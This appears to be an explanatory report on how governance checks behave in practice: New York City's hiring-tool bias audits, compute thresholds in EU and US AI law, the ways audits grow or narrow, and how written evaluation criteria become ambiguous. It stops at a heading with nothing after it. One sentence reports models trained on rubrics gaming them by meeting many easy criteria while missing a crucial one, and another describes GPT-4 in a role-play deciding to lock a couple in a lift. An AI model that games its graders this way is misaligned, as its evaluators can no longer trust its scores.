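The median method missed a low ratio three times and raised a false alarm once. The first miss is trivial, because the two figures are almost the same but fall on either side of 0.8, while the other two are substantial. The ratio of averages was above 0.8 in all four cases, and it also missed a larger disparity that the median method caught. For Black applicants scored by model 3, the ratio of averages was 0.84, compared with 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the actual cut-off. The city's change therefore improved the measure, but it still didn't match how employers use scores.

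Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every possible cut-off: the average impact ratio across all cut-offs, and the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the applicants of two or more ethnicities scored by model 3, the average is 0.83 and the proportion is 0.65, so the average would not have revealed the problem either. When an employer has a fixed cut-off, the researchers prefer to calculate the ratio at that cut-off.

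### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, if the report specified it, one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

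In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, either alone or combined with sex.

This doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, because an audit can include up to 23 ratios, some of them for small groups, and a few will be low by chance. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants and is equally likely to advance applicants from any group. In a group of 30 people, there is about a 10% chance that it will advance fewer than 12, which gives a ratio below 0.8 if the group selected most often has a rate of 0.5.

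In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. The definition rules this out, because each group's selection rate is supposed to be divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as that benchmark. Suppose a tool advances 50% of White applicants, 40% of Black applicants and three of the four Native Hawaiian applicants. If the auditor follows the definition literally, the highest rate is 75% and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.53. If the auditor decides that four people are too few to serve as a benchmark, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8 and the ratio for Native Hawaiians is 1.5. The rules also let auditors leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results.

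Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of a client's dataset that would give excellent results. Others said that some auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

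Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had no connection to hiring. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another, the data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

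Even real records may come from other companies. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, as long as it contributes any data it has. Suppose Employer A's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The other employers in the pool set a different cut-off and together advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, so Employer A can publish a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

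Vendors sometimes claimed far more than this evidence could support. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't include the size of any group or the number of applicants left out. Another audit used only test data and showed its results on a dashboard where every item was green, for "clear".

### How much the missing applicants could change

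Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group and the tool rejected every one, the group's selection rate would be at its lowest. If it selected every one, the rate would be at its highest:

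s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the top group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio. Take a group with 100 known applicants, 40 of them selected, in an audit where 25 applicants are of unknown group and the top group's rate is 0.5. The audit would report a ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly on the four-fifths line. The lowest possible selection rate is 40 / 125 = 0.32 and the highest is 65 / 125 = 0.52, so the ratio could lie anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. (At the upper end, this group would itself have become the most selected one.)

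Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so they also tried dividing them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. In the example, if the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it would get 5 of the 25 missing ones, and the range would shrink to between 0.76 and 0.86. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%.

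The 28% still allows for the possibility that the tool rejected all of a group's missing applicants, which is also unlikely. Both figures show how often the published number isn't enough to tell whether a tool falls below 0.8, not how many tools actually do. The auditors could have narrowed the ranges, because the tool's decisions about the missing applicants were recorded even though the applicants' race or sex was not. One of the study's ten recommendations is to report selection rates for those applicants.

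### Null compliance

Most employers published neither a bias audit nor a notice telling applicants about a hiring tool. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

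It would be natural to infer that the other 95% were breaking the law, but the researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document. An employer may

- not use such a tool,
- not know about the law,
- have decided that its tool isn't covered,
- still be waiting for an auditor,
- have had an audit done and chosen to withhold it,
- have sent the notice to applicants by email or post, or
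- have put the documents somewhere that nobody can find.

Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, a term that doesn't imply that a particular employer did anything wrong. Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

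Deliberate withholding matters most for interpreting the published ratios, because employers with good ratios have less to fear from publishing them. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This could be rational, since the maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more and a bad ratio would be evidence for the plaintiff.

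The results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would score below that threshold. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report showing low ratios in two demographic categories. They can't prove that selective publication caused the pattern, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. But if employers withhold bad results, the published ratios will make the tools on the market look better than they are, even if every published ratio is accurate.

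Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. This way of counting and their larger, later collection help explain the apparent contradiction.

### Enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

The DCWP was supposed to catch employers that ignored the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

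The agency relied mainly on complaints, but complaints rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer being reported (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Applicants would also struggle to know when to complain, because an employer that has decided it is exempt doesn't have to disclose the tool.

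The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits, which it found through lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. No court or agency has confirmed these potential violations. The DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise. The 32 companies had chosen to publish their audits, so they may have been among the more careful employers.

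In its reply, the DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. However, their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

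The agency has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November, the law firm WilmerHale was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools, among other precautions, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Pricing and subscriptions are also priorities for the agency, and it is unclear how much of the new effort has gone into Local Law 144.

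### Is partial disclosure better than none?

Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed approved of the law's aims but agreed that it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out wrong, and argued that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better".

This defence has some merit. Before the law, applicants and researchers had almost no such figures about the tools employers were using. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish them, and about half of those audits disclosed a ratio that looked bad for the employer. Some interviewees saw benefits inside companies too. One said that clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. Another said that preparing for an audit had led clients to think about how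 they used AI more generally. A published ratio could also give a rejected applicant a starting point for a lawsuit, though one auditor thought the burden of proof would still be impossible to meet.

The defence is weaker when people mistake a partial statistic for proof that a tool is fair. An applicant who sees favourable scores may reasonably believe that someone has checked the tool, even if the scores came from invented data, whereas an applicant who sees no figures knows that there is no public evidence of testing. The law also gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them, so requiring more detail without better enforcement might lead fewer employers to publish.

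The law's supporters expected applicants to use the audits to decide whether to apply or to ask for a different process, where one was available. Applicants would need to know how the alternative compares, but no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters. Applicants would also need to understand the audits, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports they read explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide.

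## How does the scope of an audit or compliance check grow or shift?

In New York, lobbying narrowed the definition of a hiring tool before the audits began. The scope of a check can also change because auditors test more items. A rule may come to cover more or fewer systems even if nobody amends it. Someone may reuse a test for a purpose its designers never considered, or claim more from a result than the evidence supports. Auditors and legislators also change scope on purpose, sometimes to fix a check that was too narrow, so not every change is scope creep.

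### Adding items to a bias audit

New York's law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios and little else. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a longer audit that they carry out under the same law for the company BABL AI. Eight of its 14 criteria concern the statistics, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment.

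To meet the governance criteria, a company must make a person or committee responsible for the risk of bias, define their duties and show that they have carried them out. That person or committee must also have enough influence to change the product. For the risk assessment, the company must identify how its tool could cause bias and evaluate those risks from the point of view of the people affected. The statistical criteria also go beyond the city's rules, for example by requiring the company to report margins of error and explain any ratio below 0.8.

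Lam and colleagues added these items because the ratio depends on choices the company has already made, such as which data to use and what counts as being selected. In one of their examples, hiring software displays candidates in pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The city's formula gives a perfect ratio of 1, but if the first page lists 16 men and four women, the ratio for reaching that page is 0.25. A statistician who knew about the pages could calculate the second ratio, so Lam and colleagues want the auditor who reviews the risk assessment to pass such findings on.

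Galdon Clavell and González Sendino sell two versions of their auditing software. ITACA_144, which they call a "lite" version, runs the tests that New York requires. The full version, ITACA_OS, also examines the data that goes into a tool and the decisions people make after the tool runs. They compare judging a hiring process by its model alone to judging a dish by one ingredient. In New York, they also use census data to show clients how closely their hires match the city's population.

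This census benchmark tests something different from the impact ratio. Suppose Black people make up 10% of an employer's applicants and the tool advances every group at the same rate. All the ratios are 1, but Black residents make up about 20% of the city in the census figures the researchers use. The employer may be advertising in the wrong places, which the impact ratio would not show. But the tool may not have caused the gap, and the whole city is a poor comparison for a job that requires a rare licence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say openly that they want audits to set a standard as well as measure. Their addition therefore changes what the audit is meant to test, from equal treatment of applicants to a representative workforce.

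Both additions are plausible ways to fix a narrow proxy, but neither paper reports how often the extra checks found bias that the required ratios missed.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, largely decides which developers of the largest AI models face the strictest rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, but applies its heaviest duties only to developers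 with annual revenue above $500 million.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip used for training AI, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold. They estimate that the computing for such a run would have cost about $7 million in 2024.

Regulators care about harm, but compute is only indirectly related to it. More compute tends to lower a model's training loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5.

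Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds are likely to fail. Researchers can predict fairly well how loss falls as compute grows, but not when a particular dangerous ability will appear. At the time, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Small models also increasingly outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This comparison is of size rather than compute, and a small model can use more compute by training on more data. Still, better data and training methods do reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

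Hooker also found loopholes. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer who kept that data just under half of the total would face a threshold a thousand times higher, even if the model were just as useful for designing a pathogen. The rules also didn't specify how to count the compute used by a product that passes each request through several small models.

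Heim and Koessler accept much of this and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" themselves. They defend its use in regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design. Developers could deliberately do badly on a benchmark to avoid regulation, but with a given training method they can't cut compute without making the model less capable. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an initial filter to select the models that developers and regulators examine closely. The results of that examination would determine the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not define when a risky activity may go ahead.

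Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what happens once a model crosses the threshold. If the main consequence is further testing, covering a harmless model wastes some money but does little other harm. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem for the defence of the threshold, because it may go unexamined. The Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if someone notices the model first.

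Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. The EU already defines the risk of poverty relatively, as an income below 60% of the median. A percentile would make regulators' workload more predictable, but it can't show whether models are becoming more dangerous overall. If developers released 200 models in a year, the top 5% would be ten models, whether two or fifty of the 200 were dangerous. Heim and Koessler would also object to using capability tests in the first filter, because developers can't run them before the model exists.

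### How a fixed threshold changes its coverage

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler estimate that they grow by a factor of about four each year. At that pace, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months. In 2024, Hooker expected the EU's threshold to cover only a handful of models when it took effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

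Falling prices also bring smaller companies into scope. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026.

Meanwhile, powerful models can stay below a training-compute threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model can become more capable by doing more computation each time someone uses it, which training compute doesn't measure. This has limits, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in this computation. A threshold that included it would also depend on how customers use the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds another loophole, distillation, in which a developer needs much less compute because it trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

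Improvements made after the main training run have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25.

The method of counting compute also affects who is covered. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. Heim and Koessler would exclude it, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep remeasuring. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, but in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, it added 14%. With 14% added, a run of 9 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold under the EU's method but not under theirs.

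Regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Evidence that models just above it are harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would the burden on smaller companies.

### EU rules in late 2026

The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technology. In late November 2026, the official online text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still listed the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

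The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi had written that tens of models would pass the regulatory threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Coverage may also depend on how lawyers interpret the Act. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) warns companies that the Act may apply to models they never release publicly.

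The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and safety software in medical devices, which don't depend on compute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the scope of those rules and of the Act's outright bans:

| Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| New definition of "safety component" | Fewer systems count as high-risk | The old wording was unclear and could have covered too many |
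| Machinery moves to its own law | Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly, with equivalent rules due by August 2028 | The two laws might overlap |
| High-risk duties start later | December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready |
| Ban on AI that creates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | More systems are prohibited | "Nudification" apps had spread |
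| More organisations may use sensitive personal data to detect bias | Wider permission, but no new duty to test | Bias also arises in systems outside the high-risk group |

A safety component is now one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The developer decides the intended purpose and could try to avoid the rules by calling a feature a convenience, but the test for dangerous failures limits this. For example, software that adjusts a lift's doors to shorten waiting times has no safety purpose, but it would still count if a malfunction could crush a passenger.

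The new ban covers apps built to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards against them. Developers of general image generators therefore now have to check whether their systems meet these conditions.

### Reusing a test or threshold

California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have extended a compute threshold from AI models to data centre customers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that data centres would have had to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. This would have spared smaller customers the paperwork. But the amount of computing power a customer uses may not show whether they are training such a model. A customer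 above the threshold might be running a popular chatbot instead, and one who spread a training run across several data centres might stay below the threshold at each.

Compute could acquire other uses without new legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might use compute to judge a system's risk even where no law sets a threshold. If a court relied on compute alone to decide which precautions a developer should have taken, it would be using the measure in a way Heim and Koessler advise against.

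SB 1047 never took effect, so evidence on whether this kind of reuse does harm has to come from elsewhere, such as the health-care algorithm discussed earlier. Hospitals chose patients by predicted cost, a measure better suited to payments between insurers.

### Claims that outgrow the evidence

People can also overstate what a result shows without changing the test, as when a vendor in New York presented its audit as proof that no bias influenced its software. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a subtler version, which they call *bias laundering*. An institution makes a political choice about what a system should predict, and its engineers turn that choice into a technical target. An auditor checks the system against the target, and the institution then presents the result to the public with the authority of an audit. For example, a welfare agency might use a tool to decide whose benefits to suspend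 on suspicion of fraud. An audit finds that the tool makes errors equally often for every ethnic group, and the agency calls the policy fair, although the auditor never considered whether suspicion alone justifies suspending benefits. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

Financial auditors are partly protected against such claims because they choose among four types of opinion with defined meanings. One is a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion and must explain why. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent. Their own procedure ends with a certificate, and they warn that even a simple pass or fail may be hard to interpret without shared norms.

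### What causes scope to change

Public incidents can lead legislators to add prohibitions, as happened in Europe with nudification apps. Auditors can also add items because of liability. Lam and colleagues warn that without standard practices, auditors may be liable for assuring the public that a system is sound when it isn't, which gives them a reason to ask for more evidence than the law requires.

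Auditors may also have a commercial reason to expand an audit. Lam and colleagues disclose that their company benefits if more organisations adopt audits, and the full version of ITACA is a larger product than the law requires. They therefore have an interest in finding the law's minimum inadequate whether or not it is, though this doesn't make their criticisms wrong. Competition can also shrink audits. A client that dislikes 14 criteria can look for an auditor with fewer, a practice known as opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues say that little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible.

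In the cases described here, including the campaign in New York, lobbying has mostly pushed for narrower coverage. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so commercial interests were not the only reason to reconsider the threshold.

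Vague mandates leave more room for all of these pressures. Laws that require AI audits seldom specify a procedure, so auditors have to decide what to examine. But Lam and colleagues expect that very restrictive requirements would reduce an audit to box-ticking.

Governments may also imitate each other. Hooker thinks the American thresholds probably influenced the debate in Europe, and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on their "signaling power". The EU chose a threshold ten times lower, so any influence was more on the approach than on the number.

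### How common is scope creep?

There is little evidence about how often audits grow by accident. Lam and colleagues and ITACA's developers each describe their own work, and both added items deliberately. Studies of New York's audits counted what employers had published, but didn't follow the same audit from year to year to see which items changed and why. Researchers would need such year-to-year records to tell scope creep from planned improvement.

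The evidence on coverage is somewhat better because researchers can estimate how much compute a model used, but the figure of 165 models is a forecast. EU legislators changed the definition of a safety component to prevent regulators from classifying too many systems as high-risk. They did so before the high-risk duties applied to anyone, so the change doesn't prove that regulators had already classified too many.

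### The costs of a longer checklist

Suppose a checklist for a medical chatbot has ten equally weighted items, three of which test whether it recognises emergencies. If the hospital adds thirty items about privacy, tone and record-keeping, the emergency items fall from 30% of the score to 7.5%. With a pass mark of 80%, a chatbot that fails only the three emergency items would score 70% on the short list and fail, but 92.5% on the long list and pass. Models trained on rubrics exploited the same weakness by meeting many easy criteria to make up for missing a crucial point.

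The hospital could avoid this by requiring the chatbot to pass every item, as Lam and colleagues do in their audits. But then false alarms accumulate. If each of *n* independent checks wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − 0.95^n

If each check has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% with ten checks and 87% with forty. At the same error rate, going from Lam and colleagues' eight statistical criteria to all 14 criteria would raise it from 34% to 51%. Real checks often overlap, which makes the increase smaller. If all forty checks always made the same mistake about the same systems, the chance would stay at 5%.

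To keep the overall chance of at least one false alarm at 40% with forty independent checks, the hospital would have to reduce each check's false-alarm rate to about 1.3%. It could demand stronger evidence before failing an item, but it would then probably miss more real faults.

The burden grows even faster when a rule covers more systems and each one faces more checks. If all 165 models in the 2028 forecast were sound and a regulator ran ten such checks on each, it would have to investigate about 80 false alarms. With forty checks per model, it would have to investigate 330.

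## Why do written criteria become more ambiguous as they are applied?

The error rates for a longer checklist apply only if evaluators agree on what each item requires. Evaluators may well agree in ordinary cases, but in new ones they can disagree about wording that once seemed clear, as the hospital's nurses did about "when appropriate".

### Open texture

A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. A dictionary won't settle the question, because the people who wrote the rule never thought about toy cars. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture* in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

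Hart gave two reasons why rules can't avoid this. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly unsettled. Those who banned vehicles from the park decided that quiet mattered more than letting people drive through it, but they never decided whether quiet mattered more than children's fun. Whoever rules on the toy car therefore has to make a new choice about what the rule is for. New York's auditors faced this kind of choice when they had to decide whether a tiny group could supply the "highest" selection rate in an impact ratio.

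Language models have the same difficulty with rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The robot operated a lift in a city under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown insisted on going to the lobby. The law's wording supports both GPT-4's first decision, to lock them in the lift to keep them safe, and its later one, to let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

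### How compound criteria multiply disagreement

Many criteria contain several terms, each with its own open texture. Suppose two evaluators check whether an answer is accurate, clear, complete, relevant and safe. If they agree on each term 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all five is

0.9^5 = 0.59

With ten terms, they would agree on all of them only 35% of the time.

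Two evaluators will agree on the overall verdict more often than they agree on every term, since they can fail the same answer for different reasons. Suppose an answer must pass five independent terms, and on each term the evaluators agree on 90% of answers and each pass 90%. They then reach the same verdict about 71% of the time. But to fix a failed answer, a developer also needs to know why it failed.

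Disagreements may also cluster. If they all fall on the same few difficult answers, agreement on all five terms could stay close to 90%. Splitting the criterion into five separate items would show which term the evaluators disagree about, but they would still have to resolve the disagreement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that the more dimensions a rubric specifies, the more they can interfere with one another when a model judge applies them.

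### Criteria that emerge from grading

People also change their criteria while they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria for a language model's outputs, writes several automatic checks for each criterion, and picks the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

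All nine participants had built products with language models, and each had up to 40 minutes with the tool. Most worked on the task the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entries.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants required every entry to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* entries be proper nouns.

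Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while the other accepted Nike listed without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same check, which searched the output for "#". This check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs.

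Shankar and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't fully settle their criteria in advance, because they need criteria to grade outputs but discover the criteria by grading. The researchers doubt that more time would have solved the problem, though a study of nine people in one short session can't establish that. Grades can also hide changes in an evaluator's criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

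*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 12 practitioners who used a model to score essays, job applications, products or the urgency of patients' injuries. Although these participants had experience with model judges, they too discovered their criteria gradually as they looked at the scores. One wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be exhaustive. The two studies share some researchers, so the second isn't an independent replication, but it covers a wider range of tasks.

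### Refinement or overfitting?

The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. To see how outputs affect criteria, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write criteria once before reading any answers and once after.

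They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from such professionals. Each participant read a request, such as one for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. The participant then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising the criteria or adding new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

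The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable or well laid out until they had seen some answers. They then wrote an average of 4.2 about understandability and 1.4 about layout. Some additions clearly drew on professional knowledge. When an answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other additions described what an answer had already done. After one answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should give that verdict right away.

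Experts, lay users and models wrote more similar criteria after reading the answers, often about features that the answers contained. Szymanski and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether this was real refinement or overfitting, meaning that the criteria suited these particular answers too closely to work well on others.

Their study couldn't settle whether the answers helped people understand the task or led them to overfit their criteria, because everyone working on a request saw the same three answers. An experiment could show different answers to different groups. If the groups still arrived at similar criteria, the answers had probably helped them understand the task, but overfitting would be more likely if each group's criteria resembled the answers it had seen. Another group could spend the extra 15 minutes without seeing any answers, to test whether some of the changes came from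 having more time to think.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria from the task alone and later check the answers for errors and omissions, but they haven't tested whether this produces better evaluations. They are more worried about criteria that models write after reading answers. The experts and lay users often added criteria because an answer got something wrong or left something out, but the models mostly described what the answer contained, so an error could become a requirement.

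### Several criteria, one impression

Evaluators may also merge criteria that are meant to be separate. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), three evaluators graded answers from four chatbots over three rounds. In the first round, they scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, depth, consistency and bias, and explained each score. They often explained a score with reasons that belonged to a different criterion, treating correctness as depth, for instance, or relevance as consistency. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had compressed the criteria into a few impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer seemed.

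The researchers tried to make the task easier in the second round by removing the names of the criteria and leaving only the questions, but the confusion continued. One evaluator gave an answer about travelling to a meeting the lowest score for relevance because it contained no train schedule. Another made almost the same complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment. In the third round, which used yes-or-no questions, all three gave one answer the same score for different reasons. One thought it was out of date, another that it was incomplete, and the third that it was off topic.

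The study had only three evaluators, all from the research team, so it can't show how common this is. The researchers also changed the tasks and forms between rounds, so they can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of the new questions. But if evaluators do grade this way, the arithmetic for compound criteria changes, because a fluent answer could raise all five scores from both evaluators. They would then agree more often, even though their five scores contained little more information than one.

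Researchers can check for the same tendency in a model judge by testing how well its scores on the separate criteria predict its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which these scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. The unexplained variation could come from considerations that aren't in the rubric or from random noise.

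### Model judges that overlook the criterion

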